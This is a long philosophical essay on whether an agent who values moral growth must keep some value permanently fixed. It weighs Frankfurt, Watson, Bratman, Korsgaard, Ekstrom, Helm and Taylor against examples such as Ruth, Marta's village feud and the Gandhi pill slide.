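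Solving one problem can therefore leave the other unsolved. If human psychology allowed no desires above the third order, the series would end there, but Ben's highest desire might still be one he had picked up from his friends. If Ben somehow had an endless series of desires, each approving of the one below it, no level would lack support. But if the second desire has no authority merely because it is higher than the first, the same is true of every desire further up the series.

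Thalberg pressed the problem of authority by asking why we should identify people with their higher-order volitions, when psychologists such as Freud have taught us that the darker parts of the mind are just as much a part of us. Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, answers with a variation on a biblical story. Tamar loves her son but also hates him, because he looks like the man who raped her, and one day she hits him. Afterwards she may repent and regard the blow as a loss of control, or she may accept that she hates the child. Stump argues that even in the second case, Tamar is identified with her hatred because she assents to it, and this assent is a second-order volition. The hatred alone can't identify her with it, since she feels it in both cases.

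This is a good reply to Thalberg, but it doesn't show that second-order desires have authority because they are higher-order. On Stump's revised version of the theory, they matter because they express the agent's reasoning, good or bad, about what is worth pursuing, and an agent without the capacity to reason would not be a person. Their authority comes from their origin in that reasoning, which is also where Watson had looked for it.

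### Where a desire comes from

Watson contrasts two views of practical reason. In David Hume's view, we use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. In Plato's view, we also use reason to judge what is good, and the judgement itself moves us to act. If a table listed the value of each possible outcome, Hume would have us use reason only to calculate which action does best by those values, whereas Plato would have us use it to set them. Watson takes from Plato the idea that valuing and desiring are independent sources of motivation.

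A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing even a small value in doing so. Lasting desires can also be like this. Watson imagines a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees nothing to be said for acting on them. By contrast, someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for himself can admit that he is giving up something good. More commonly, people value what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest.

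On this view, valuing differs from desiring in the source of the motivation, not its content. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, needs nourishment or enjoys food, and we can't tell which just from knowing that she wants to eat. Likewise, we can't tell where a desire comes from just from knowing that it is about another desire.

Putting a desire or aversion in moral language doesn't make it part of a person's values either. Watson describes a man whose upbringing has left him with an aversion to divorce, which persists although he sees no justification for staying married. The man may feel guilty and find himself thinking that divorce is wicked, but Watson groups this aversion with the appetites because it doesn't depend on what the man now judges to be good. On his account, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as defining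 a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have worked this out, but thinks that everyone has some long-term aims and principles they would defend.

These values mostly concern what to do. As Watson reads Frankfurt, an agent looks over the desires he already has and decides which should move him. Watson thinks people more often ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and they may settle on one they had never wanted before. A woman who has planned a quiet evening might decide she ought to visit a lonely neighbour. Her reasons for visiting are then also reasons to want her new desire to prevail over her desire to stay at home. She has a second-order volition, but only because she has already judged that she should visit.

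Watson's theory does, however, allow for values that are about desires. Watson observes that many people would feel a loss if their hunger vanished and they lived on tasteless capsules, because they value having an appetite as well as satisfying it. A growth value can therefore be a genuine value on this account if, as with other values, the agent judges it to be part of a good life.

Watson came to acknowledge a difficulty with his own account. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* have been conditioned to like their lives, and they might well have second-order volitions that succeed in moving them. In the 1982 anthology, Watson uses them as an objection to Frankfurt and concedes in a footnote that the point applies equally to *Free Agency*, since conditioning can produce judgements about the good life as well as desires. He suggests that freedom also involves being able to reflect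 critically on one's values and change them as a result, which brings him close to the subject of growth. He adds that the notion of practical thought on which this relies "remains dark".

A person may even feel estranged from her own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing so. If this is possible, a motive can come from the agent's judgement without being her own. Watson's positive theory may therefore fail to solve the problem of authority. His criticism of Frankfurt doesn't depend on that theory, because one doesn't need to know what gives a desire authority to see that being higher-order doesn't.

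### A growth value among other values

Ruth's wish to have the right moral views is about all her other values, but it doesn't necessarily rank above them. A newspaper's proofreader reads every article without having any say in which ones the paper prints. Similarly, a growth value may apply to all of Ruth's other values and still be only one of the things she weighs.

Suppose she could spend a year abroad working with refugees, and she expects this to correct her views about what she owes to foreigners. Her teenage son is ill and wants her at home. Valuing growth gives her a reason to go, but her love for her son gives her a reason to stay. If higher-order values had authority because of their order, staying would be a kind of defeat, like the unwilling addict's relapse. On Watson's view, she has to ask which course is more worth taking. If she decides to stay, a first-order value has prevailed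 over a higher-order one without any failure of self-control.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that valuing growth shows what an agent is like underneath its changing goals. Ruth's wish to improve might come from a mother who criticised her constantly, and it might persist, like the aversion to divorce, after she had stopped seeing any point in it. It would still be a desire about her values, and she would still express it in moral terms, but it wouldn't be one of her values in Watson's sense. For it to be one, she has to judge improvement worth pursuing. Part of her reason may be that mistaken moral views lead people to treat others badly. If so, some of the importance of growth comes from her concern for other people, which is a value at the supposedly lower level.

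The relocation claim, that Ruth will keep her growth value while her other values change, has a similar problem. The picture of levels makes this look natural because we expect a governing value to stay in place while it rearranges the values below it. Without that picture, the growth value and her other values can count against each other. If Ruth comes to suspect that self-examination has made her cold, the coldness will seem bad to her because of her affection for other people.

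The numerical example in the previous section fits this, since the growth term had influence only through the size of its bonus and got no extra weight for being about the agent's own goals.

A defender of the relocation claim can reply that the claim never needed the levels, because whatever weighs Ruth's growth value against her love for her son is what really governs her and stays fixed. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. What governs Ruth is now her whole set of values, which Watson calls her standpoint, and it includes the same ordinary concerns that the relocation claim allowed to change. The defender would have to find some part of it that must stay the same through every revision, and could no longer pick out the growth value just because it is about her other values. Ruth may care about improvement more than anything else, but then it comes first because she judges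 that it should, and she can reconsider that judgement too, unless something other than its level puts it beyond question.

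## Proposed ways to end the regress of desires

If Ruth's wish to improve gets no authority from being about her other values, something else has to explain why it, or any other desire, counts as her own view. Since 1975, philosophers have proposed several explanations, each of which identifies a point at which a person can reasonably stop asking whether a desire is really hers. An explanation supports the relocation claim if it requires her to keep what she finds at that point permanently.

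### Deciding without reservation

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that a desire does not have authority just because it is about another desire. He proposed instead that the series of desires ends with a wholehearted decision, one made without reservation.

Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, reconstructs the argument, which compares deciding to be moved by a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice could go on checking forever. But if her results agree and she believes that no further accurate check would change her answer, it isn't arbitrary to stop. In the same way, a person who decides to be moved by a certain desire, and believes that more reflection wouldn't change her decision, makes the desire her own.

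But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone is confident about it. Like Watson, Adrian Piper finds Frankfurt's 1971 answer arbitrary. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that we need criteria for rational final ends, some way to tell which ends are worth having for their own sake. Without them, Piper adds, Watson's appeal to values only moves the regress from desires to values.

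Piper's criticism of wholeheartedness comes from a dispute about utilitarians, who keep each of their attachments only on condition that it maximises well-being. John Rawls thought that someone so ready to give up her attachments would hardly be a distinct person. Frankfurt replied that if a utilitarian thinks it extremely unlikely that she will ever have to give up her friends, for example, her commitment to them can be as wholehearted as her expectation of keeping them. She may be wrong, but that only means she is taking a risk. Piper answers that if the utilitarian's expectation is unqualified, she hasn't taken the risk seriously. Her commitment is then unjustified, because she hasn't allowed for the chance that she will have to revise it.

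The criticism works against someone who ignores the risk, but a person can be confident and still remember that she may be wrong. Suppose Ruth has a hundred moral views and thinks each is 98 per cent likely to survive further reflection. She has little reason to reopen any particular one. But if the chances are independent, the probability that all hundred survive is about 13 per cent, so she can be nearly wholehearted about each view and still expect to revise at least one.

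A wholehearted decision also doesn't give a person a motive to protect the view she has settled on. Similarly, someone who stops checking a sum doesn't hide the figures from an auditor, because she expects an audit to confirm her answer. If it didn't, she would have a reason to change her answer.

### Having no interest in change

A person can also make a decision without identifying with it. Ben might decide to be tough and then feel that the decision was never really his. If he needed another decision to make it his, the regress would start again. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt therefore replaced decision with satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no interest in making changes.

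Satisfaction in this sense requires only that the person isn't inclined to change anything, not that she performs a further act of approval. Peeters quotes Frankfurt's argument that if satisfaction required some attitude, we would have to ask whether she was satisfied with that attitude too, and so on endlessly. Without that requirement, there is no further attitude to ask about.

Frankfurt allows that a satisfied person may know that her condition could be improved with no net loss and simply not care. Ruth does care about improving, so if the regress ends only in contentment, she doesn't seem to have reached the end.

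One reply is that Ruth is satisfied with her wish to improve. On Frankfurt's account, a higher-order desire makes a lower-order desire a person's own only if she is satisfied with the higher-order one, which doesn't require her to be satisfied with all her moral views. Ruth may be dissatisfied with her view of what she owes to foreigners while being entirely satisfied with her wish to improve it. This reply seems to repeat the relocation claim.

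But a person can have no interest in changing something without having an interest in keeping it. One tenant with no wish to move may leave without fuss when the lease runs out, while another would go to court to stay. To be satisfied, Ruth only needs to be like the first tenant. She would still refuse a drug that made her content with her present views, because she cares about being right. Her satisfaction with that concern gives her no further motive to refuse.

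The more serious problem is that merely lacking concern to change a desire may not be enough to make it someone's own. Rostbøll argues that the satisfied person comes close to being a wanton, since neither is concerned to change what moves her. Frankfurt anticipated this and required the lack of concern to be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll replies that the person can hardly make this evaluation without judging whether a change would be desirable. If she makes that judgement, we can ask whether she identifies with it, and satisfaction was supposed to end questions of this kind.

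Following the philosopher David Velleman, Peeters adds that depression can also leave a person with no interest in change. If nursing her father wore Ruth out so much that she stopped wanting to change anything, it would be strange to say she had finally found out where she stood.

It is also unclear whether contentment is a good aim. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) recalls the Romantic worry that people can't mature if their attitudes never struggle to correct one another, and notes that Frankfurt denied this without giving a convincing argument against it. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal of wholeheartedness makes ambivalence look like a defect. It recommends humility instead, because people learn and grow through loss and transformation.

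Frankfurt's account is compatible with some of this. Ruth's sense of fairness and her compassion had to conflict before one could correct the other, but she could wholeheartedly want to improve throughout the conflict. If she became ambivalent about that wish too, Frankfurt would say that for a while there was no fact about where she stood. That seems a fair description of someone in the middle of a deep change, but it is no reason for her to avoid one.

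### What a person cannot help loving

Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, found a stopping point that doesn't depend on decisions. He begins with a regress about importance. Something is important only if it makes a difference, and that difference must also be important, so we can't establish that one thing is important without already knowing that another is. Frankfurt ends the regress with the fact of what a person actually cares about. She can work out what she should care about only from what she already cares about, and some of that isn't up to her.

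The clearest case is love, by which Frankfurt means a concern for the good of something for its own sake that a person can't start or stop just by deciding to. She may love a child, a tradition or a moral ideal. Parents usually see their children as valuable because they love them, rather than the other way around. Love differs from an addict's craving because the lover wholeheartedly endorses it, so its power over her comes from her own will.

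Love and similar concerns also limit what a person can will. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but thinks anyone who had it would have a defect of the will. Most people couldn't bring themselves to make that choice, and there would already be something wrong with anyone who had to think it over.

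Frankfurt's account of caring is much closer to goal preservation than his earlier proposals were. He holds that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, at least until one has achieved it, and to be ready to refresh the desire if it fades. On his view, a wholehearted lover can't bring herself to do things that would weaken her love. The realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' model also keep their goals, but because they have compared the consequences.

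Frankfurt says that some concerns are universal among rational people, including staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with others and being free from endless boredom. He thinks the limits these concerns set on the will never change. But many loves are personal, and even within one life, "love comes and it goes". If Ruth's wish to improve is a love of a moral ideal, it could be one of these personal loves and might not last. The values Frankfurt treats as permanent are mostly ordinary first-order ones, such as the love of living. If he is right about them, people have fixed goals, but not at the higher level where the relocation claim puts them.

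Frankfurt's account also limits growth to several kinds of correction. Someone may find that her love of success interferes with her love of peace of mind, and discover which she loves more by learning more about both. She may also have misunderstood herself or the thing she loves. Once she has learned as much as she can about these matters, there is "nothing else to get right".

Ruth would probably not accept that. Suppose she learned everything relevant about foreigners and about herself, and found that she still cared only about her compatriots. According to Frankfurt, she would have nothing left to correct, but she thinks she might still be mistaken. He could reply that if this troubles her, she must also love something else, such as fairness. That may well be true of Ruth, but the reply doesn't apply to someone who isn't troubled. Frankfurt accepts that reason may be unable to settle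 a conflict with such a person.

### Policies that can be revised

Michael Bratman keeps the hierarchy but puts policies at the top instead of desires. He starts from ordinary planning. Someone who intends to visit Leeds on Friday buys a ticket, turns down other invitations, and doesn't reopen the question without a special reason. A policy is a plan for a class of situations. A *self-governing policy*, such as giving no weight to a desire for revenge, is about one's own deliberation.

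Bratman agrees with Watson that a further desire would only compete with the others. In *Structures of Agency*, he argues that self-governing policies are different because of how they organise a person's life over time. When Ruth forms an intention, it refers to her future self as the person who will carry it out. A belief or an ordinary desire may last just as long without linking her to her future self in this way. On a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, such links help to make her the same person over time. Bratman infers that the policies that create most of these links have the best claim to settle what she really wants.

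She must also be satisfied with the policy, which for Bratman means only that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies. Requiring a policy avoids the problem that depression raised for Frankfurt, since someone who is too tired to object to a desire doesn't thereby have a policy in its favour.

These policies are meant to be stable. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes this attitude to existing plans as "a modest plan conservatism". But Bratman holds that self-governing policies are still open to rational revision. Ruth might have a policy of taking criticism seriously from people her views affect, and later change it in light of her other policies. Millgram compares this to Otto Neurath's ship, which its crew rebuild at sea one plank at a time. Ruth can't drop every policy at once, but she might eventually replace them all. This is the weak reading of the relocation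 claim, with policies as the values that guide each change.

Millgram has two objections. The first is that something can hold a person or a state together without representing their views. A police force, for example, may hold a state together without having any right to speak for it. Similarly, someone might spend years refining a fantasy about how he would make decisions if he were rich, including a rule for giving money to universities that offered to name something embarrassing after him. The fantasy connects his past to his future, and he doesn't want to change it, but he knows that it doesn't represent what he thinks.

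The second objection is about how people revise their policies. Millgram imagines a German-Jewish philosophy professor in the 1930s whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of his career decisions. The supervisor tells him that things will get better. The professor has no policy of reconsidering in circumstances like these, because he never imagined them. If he drops his policies and flees, he is thinking for himself, yet it is hard to count this as his own decision on a theory that explains self-government through policies. Millgram argues that on such a theory nobody can face up to having been wrong about what would be a good reason to change their mind.

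Philosophers often respond by suggesting a better policy, such as one for emergencies. Millgram answers that even if each circumstance had a policy that covered it, it wouldn't follow that a single policy covered them all. Inferring the strong reading from the weak one is the same mistake.

The professor's case is less damaging than it looks, since Bratman doesn't claim that policies are the only form of self-government. The professor also doesn't have to change everything at once. He presumably flees because he wants to live, and Frankfurt would count living among the things he can't help loving. So he could be wrong in all his policies and still be right in some of his values. Still, the case suggests that a value can guide a deep revision even in someone who never held a principle of revising by that value. Ruth's compassion could correct her idea of fairness in this way while she was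 nursing her father.

### Being human

Of all these proposals, Christine Korsgaard's comes closest to requiring a permanent standard. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she calls a description under which a person values herself, such as mother, teacher or citizen, a *practical identity*. When a person asks whether to act on a desire, she is asking whether she could do so and still be the person she takes herself to be. If someone asks why being a teacher matters, she may appeal to another identity. She can give up most of these identities, as people do when they leave a profession, church or country.

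Korsgaard argues that being human, which she understands as being an animal that reflects on what to do, differs from our other practical identities. A reflective being needs reasons to act, and it can have reasons only if it has some practical identity. Because this need for an identity comes from being human, anyone who takes her particular identities seriously is committed to valuing her own humanity. Korsgaard gives a further argument that such a person must also value the humanity of others. The questions end here because anyone who asks for a reason to value humanity is already relying on the need for reasons that makes her human.

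G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso might live by a code of strength and honour, which would bind him as firmly as Ruth's identities bind her. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligation would be real in a sense, but held that enough reflection would lead him to a deeper obligation to give up the role. This reply depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's, which many critics doubt. David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if nobody can avoid being an agent, we can still ask why anyone should care about meeting the standards of agency, because being unavoidable doesn't make something valuable.

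If Korsgaard's argument works, Ruth has a standard that applies to every change she could rationally accept, and it rules out her old indifference to foreigners. That would support a version of the strong reading. But Ruth would have much less need to protect this value than Omohundro's book lover has to protect his love of books, because she would remain committed to valuing humanity for as long as she valued anything and reflected on it. He could lose his love of books and still pursue other goals. Ruth might stop recognising her commitment, though, and she would have reason to guard against that. Valuing humanity is also different from valuing growth, since someone could value humanity without any particular wish to improve.

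### Fitting together

Laura Ekstrom's *A Coherence Theory of Autonomy* (1993) appeals to coherence rather than to a last desire in the series. Ekstrom uses "preference" to mean, roughly, a desire about which desire to act on, formed in the search for what is good. A preference has authority for a person if it coheres with her other preferences and with what she accepts as true, so that she can answer whatever counts against it. Each gets some support from the others, like crossing answers in a crossword, where the solver can erase any one answer and leave the rest in place.

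Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, bases a similar theory on emotions. Someone who cares about a goal will normally hope to reach it, fear whatever threatens it and get angry at people who obstruct it. A single emotion might be out of character, but a consistent pattern of emotions and desires constitutes caring. Frankfurt had argued that no single attitude could end the regress and concluded that only an absence could. Helm thinks Frankfurt overlooked the possibility that many attitudes end it together. The pattern doesn't have to be perfect, so a rejected parent may wish he cared less about his child and still care.

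A coherence theory seems to favour the values a person already has. Helm's main example is Martin, an executive whose emotions and desires centre on his work. He sees that he and his children are missing something, but he feels no great loss, and he resolves to start caring about their interests. Since this resolution fits badly with most of what he feels, it might seem less his own than the indifference he wants to overcome.

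Helm answers that people can also care about what they care about, and that this shows in feelings such as pride and shame. If Martin is ashamed of wishing he were at the office during his daughter's soccer game, his shame belongs to a second pattern, which represents the kind of father he wants to be. This answer works only if he has such feelings or comes to have them. It also doesn't show that the second pattern is better than the first. If Ben spends enough years among people who admire toughness, his pride and shame may come to support toughness too.

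Neither theory requires any particular value to be permanent. Ekstrom does count both a person's current character and the power to reshape it as parts of the self. But a power isn't a goal, and whether Ruth would try to protect hers depends on what she values.

### How the value arose

Ben's case suggests that we should also ask where a value came from. Frankfurt denies this. For him, what matters is how a person manages herself now, not how she came to be that way. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls theories like Frankfurt's and Bratman's structural and contrasts them with procedural theories, including those of John Christman and Alfred Mele, who both think a person's history matters.

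On Christman's 1991 account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception and not disabled by something such as hypnosis. Suppose Ruth's wish to improve came from a mother who criticised her constantly. The wish fails the test if Ruth would have resisted this influence had she understood it, but it can pass if she would have accepted the influence despite its harshness. Her reflection only has to meet these conditions. She doesn't have to endorse it by reflecting again, so the regress doesn't start.

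Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) compares two academics who are equally devoted to their work. One developed her devotion over many years, while the other acquired hers overnight from brainwashers who copied the first woman's values. A theory that bases autonomy only on a person's present state has to treat them alike. Mele thinks the second woman lacks autonomy in this respect because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life.

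A historical theory can create its own regress if it requires every value to come from an earlier value that the person held autonomously. A child's first values couldn't meet that requirement. Mele's condition avoids the problem because it rules out only influences that bypass the capacities a person has.

Mele also discusses "practically unsheddable" values, which a person can't get rid of in her actual circumstances. A parent's devotion to a child may be like this and still be autonomous if it has the right history. Conversely, a value that someone implanted last night might be easy to drop tomorrow. Whether a value is a person's own is therefore a separate question from whether she can revise it.

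*Disputing Autonomy* objects that structural and procedural theories both treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter, so they have difficulty explaining how people claim it, dispute it and settle the dispute. If Ruth's sister said that Ruth's conscience was just their mother's criticism, Ruth might answer by giving reasons for listening to her conscience now, and both sisters would consider this relevant.

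### What has to last

The proposals differ in what must stay the same, and for how long.

| What ends the questions | What must stay the same | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A wholehearted decision | The belief that further inquiry would confirm it | Until inquiry gives a reason to reconsider |
| Satisfaction | A lack of interest in changing the endorsing desire | As long as the person remains satisfied |
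| A personal love | The love, which she can't choose to weaken while it is wholehearted | As long as the love lasts |
| A universal love | Concern for life, health and company | Permanently, if Frankfurt is right |
| Self-governing policies | Enough other policies to assess the one in question | During each revision |
| The value of humanity | A commitment to that value | As long as she acts for reasons |
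| Coherence | Enough other attitudes to assess the one in question | During each revision |
| The right history | Nothing, once the value has formed | No further time |

Only the universal loves and the value of humanity have to be unrevisable, and neither is a wish to improve. The other proposals require at most that something stay in place while the person relies on it. Personal love comes closest to a protected goal, because a wholehearted lover can't set out to end her love, though it may still end.

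Ruth's questions about her desires have to stop somewhere, but they could stop at her love for her son, or at a policy that she will revise in ten years. A defender of the relocation claim therefore can't conclude from the need for a stopping point that she must permanently value growth. The defender needs a reason specific to improvement, such as that Ruth couldn't count a change as an improvement unless she judged it by a standard that stayed the same.

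## Whether every improvement must be judged by the same standard

The third step of the relocation claim is that an agent judges all the changes it considers by one standard. If that is true of an agent's whole life, the defender has a reason why anyone who cares about improving must keep something fixed, which the regress of desires couldn't supply. The most promising argument for a lifelong standard starts from a short passage in which Watson explains why nobody can disown all her values at once.

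A person's standpoint, in Watson's sense, consists of the ends and principles from which she judges. If she disowns one of them without deceiving herself, it stops being part of her standpoint, so she must be judging it by other ends and principles that she still accepts. If she disowned all of them together, she would have nothing left to judge from, and Watson thinks she would lose her identity as an agent.

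Watson adds that although a person must have some standpoint, it doesn't follow that she has only one, or that it answers every question. He has in mind people who are divided at a single time, and he suspects that someone divided badly enough has no standpoint at all. The point also holds over time. Ruth needed some values to judge from at each revision, but Watson's argument doesn't require them to be the same values each time.

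### The order of "some" and "every"

Logical notation makes the difference between the weak and strong readings easier to see. Let *r* stand for any revision the agent would accept and *s* for any standard it might judge by. *G(s, r)* means that *s* guides *r* and that the agent doesn't question *s* while making *r*. The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is some".

$$\text{Weak reading:}\quad \forall r\, \exists s\; G(s, r)$$

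$$\text{Strong reading:}\quad \exists s\, \forall r\; G(s, r)$$

The formulas differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is some". If the strong reading is true, so is the weak one. Inferring the strong reading from the weak one is called the quantifier shift fallacy. For example, if each night some sailor is on watch, it doesn't follow that the same sailor is on watch every night.

Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach accused Aristotle of this mistake. Green (2015) explains in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that Aristotle seems to move from the claim that every action aims at some good to the claim that all actions aim at one good. Anscombe's version of the charge, which is close to the problem about desires, is that every chain of means and ends has to stop somewhere, but they need not all stop at the same place.

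Green thinks that "the good" in Aristotle's opening sentence, at least, doesn't name one good thing. It is related to particular goods as colour is related to red, so Aristotle means only that all actions aim at something good. A defender of the relocation claim could likewise say that every revision aims at the better. That is true in this sense, but "the better" then names no particular standard, just as "colour" names no particular colour.

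### Replacing every commitment

Marta grows up in a village where families feud. She is committed to obeying the village elders, standing by her family, and answering every insult. She has no higher principle for ranking these commitments. When she finds that two of them count against the third, she replaces the third with something that fits the other two.

First, a quarrel over an insult gets Marta's cousin killed. The elders had forbidden the quarrel and it has cost her family a life, so she decides to let insults pass. Some years later, the elders order her to shun her sister for marrying an outsider. Marta can't do this to family, and shunning seems to her the kind of retaliation she has given up. She stops taking orders and resolves to judge each dispute herself after hearing both sides. Then her brother quarrels with a neighbour about a well. She backs him at once, listens to the neighbour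 afterwards, and learns that her brother lied. Backing her family regardless means not hearing both sides, and it keeps quarrels alive, so she gives that up too and tries to care equally about everyone involved.

| Change | She judges by | She gives up | She adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Obedience and family loyalty | Answering insults | Forbearance |
| Second | Family loyalty and forbearance | Obedience | Hearing both sides |
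| Third | Forbearance and hearing both sides | Family loyalty | Equal concern |

After three changes, Marta has none of her original commitments. She always had a standpoint, and for each change she had two reasons that she accepted at the time. Family loyalty guided the first two changes and forbearance the last two, but nothing in the table guided all three. If a case like this is possible, the weak reading can be true of an agent when the strong reading is false.

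We could reasonably say that Marta's real standard at each stage was her whole set of commitments, but then her standard changed whenever the set did. The fourth step of the relocation claim also looks doubtful in her case, because it requires an agent to judge changes to its standard by the standard itself, whereas Marta judged each part of hers by the other parts.

### Rebuilding a ship at sea

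Marta's commitments change like the planks of Neurath's ship, to which Millgram compared Bratman's policies. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher in the Vienna Circle, was writing about knowledge rather than values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he rejected the idea that science rests on reports of experience that need no checking. He held that when a report conflicts with a theory, scientists may reject the report instead of the theory. He thought any statement could in principle be revised, though scientists can't test everything at once.

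*Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić 2024) traces the image through several of Neurath's writings, beginning in 1913. In the 1921 version, sailors who remove a beam must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship as support. Thus the ship "can be shaped entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction". The need for support at every moment corresponds to the weak reading. But if the sailors can renew the whole ship, no particular beam has to stay, contrary to the strong reading.

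By 1932, Neurath had added that imprecise expressions are always part of the ship, and that when people remove imprecision in one place, it may return in another. He means that there will always be some imprecise expressions, not that any particular one is permanent.

Zovko and Renić dislike Neurath's metaphor. They say that shipbuilders can replace planks only in dock, that a crew who pulled one out at sea would soon sink, and that philosophers who ask everyone to respect experience should have noticed this. The complaint is rather literal, but it contains a useful warning. A ship might have a keel that its crew can't remove without losing the ship, even if they can replace every other part. Marta's three commitments included nothing like a keel only because the example was built that way, so neither her story nor Neurath's image rules out that real agents have one.

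### Whether the path is only drift

Marta's story can also support the relocation claim. Suppose someone had offered her all three changes together at the start. She would have refused them all. Her code of honour treated letting insults pass as cowardice, obedience ruled out judging disputes for herself, and family loyalty ruled out caring as much about a neighbour as about her brother. A defender of the claim can ask why we should call the result improvement if the only people who approve of it are the later Martas the changes produced.

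Marta's first set of commitments, V₀, was followed by V₁, V₂ and then V₃. Each new set is better than the one just before it, judged by the earlier set's standard. If all three comparisons used the same standard, V₃ would be better than V₀ by that standard. Since they use different standards, we can't infer from them how V₃ compares with V₀ by any of those standards.

Marta could also have changed differently. When the elders forbade revenge after her cousin's death, family loyalty and honour might both have counted against obeying them. She could have replaced obedience with a commitment to destroy her family's enemies, and she would have had two reasons for this change as well. Starting from the same place and making changes in the same way, she could have become either a peacemaker or an avenger.

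*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives a starker example of this kind of slide. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer, and he refuses. He then gets an offer of the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be a pacifist. If each version of Gandhi would tolerate a drop of up to five percentage points from his own level of reluctance, the original Gandhi means to stop at 95 per cent. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent and is willing to go to 90, so the slide continues until the hundredth pill leaves him with no reluctance.

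The machine slowly lost its original goal through small errors it failed to notice. Gandhi knows exactly what each pill does, but paying attention to each step doesn't save him. Unlike Marta, he never sees the change as an improvement. He accepts becoming less reluctant to murder in exchange for a large donation. His case shows that a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result, but it doesn't show that Marta's steps did.

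Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values change to fit those of their new society. An emigrant may believe that experience has taught her to value independence more. But if she would have come to value obedience just as sincerely in another country, she has some reason to suspect that she adapted to her surroundings rather than learned that independence matters more than she had thought.

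The essay's remedy is for Gandhi to choose a limit in advance and bind himself to it. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. This is deliberate goal preservation, and for Gandhi it is clearly wise. But Marta would have set her limit using the values she started with. If she had bound herself never to favour a stranger over her brother, she would not have become someone who avenges wrongs done to strangers, but she also would not have found out that her brother was a liar.

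A fixed standard isn't enough to ensure improvement either. Someone who judges every change in his character by whether it makes him harsher toward weak people can keep that standard for forty years and get worse throughout. The slide into murder was bad because of where it led, and a fixed standard prevents such an outcome only if the standard is good.

It also matters who holds the standard. A child learning to talk gets better by the standards of a language she doesn't yet know. We can judge her progress over three years by one standard, although she didn't use it to guide herself and couldn't have protected it. Similarly, if there are moral truths, all three changes may have brought Marta closer to them without her using any one standard throughout. The relocation claim requires a standard that the agent itself uses and tries to keep, not just one by which the whole path counts as improvement.

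### Judging one step at a time

Marta still has to tell improvement from drift. One suggestion is that the later person should judge, since she knows both ways of living. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted this. According to an Oxford University Press blog post (2021), she thought that some choices change the beliefs and desires a person uses to make decisions, so the person has to weigh the pros and cons from an outlook that the choice will replace. A footnote in her *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring, and was happy about it. Since his earlier self would have disapproved, Ullmann-Margalit asks on whose behalf we are supposed to decide whether he chose well.

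We can't give a person's later view authority just because it came later. We also need to know something about how they reached it. A Gandhi who had lost his reluctance to kill would also have known both ways of living, and he might think his old self was a prig. Ruth, after taking the drug of permanent contentment, would be pleased that she took it.

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor rejects the view that we can rationally prefer one position to another only if we have criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to decide between them. Such criteria are rarely available in deep moral disagreements. Taylor proposes that we examine the transition from one position to the other and ask whether it was a gain. He describes three ways of showing that it was, each of which relies less on shared criteria than the one before.

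In the first, the new view explains the old view's failures. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, so they looked in vain for whatever pushed a cannonball along after it left the cannon. Once physicists accepted that a moving body continues unless something stops it, they could explain both the cannonball's flight and why the earlier search had failed. The old theory doesn't explain the new one in a comparable way, so only the move from old to new looks like a gain.

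In the second, the new view succeeds in a way that its opponents can't dismiss. Before Galileo, many thinkers wanted science to reveal humanity's place in a meaningful universe, and they gave little weight to practical control over nature. By their own standards they weren't failing. But they had always recognised practical ability as a minor kind of understanding and assumed it would stay minor, so they had no good explanation for the new science's enormous practical success. Taylor thinks attitudes to cruel punishments changed in a partly similar way. People had long accepted that pain was bad, but thought that terrible crimes upset a cosmic order which only terrible punishments could restore. When they stopped believing in that order, the badness of pain came to matter more.

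Taylor's third way doesn't require even this common ground. Pete, the eldest child in his family, is always shouting at his parents and feeling cheated. With some help, he realises that he has been vaguely assuming that the eldest deserves more than the others. He would never have agreed to this if someone had stated it plainly, and once he sees it clearly he can't go on believing it. Pete is confident that he has grown because he reached his new view by clearing up a confusion, not because he measured both views against a separate standard, much as someone who rubs her eyes and looks again trusts the second look more.

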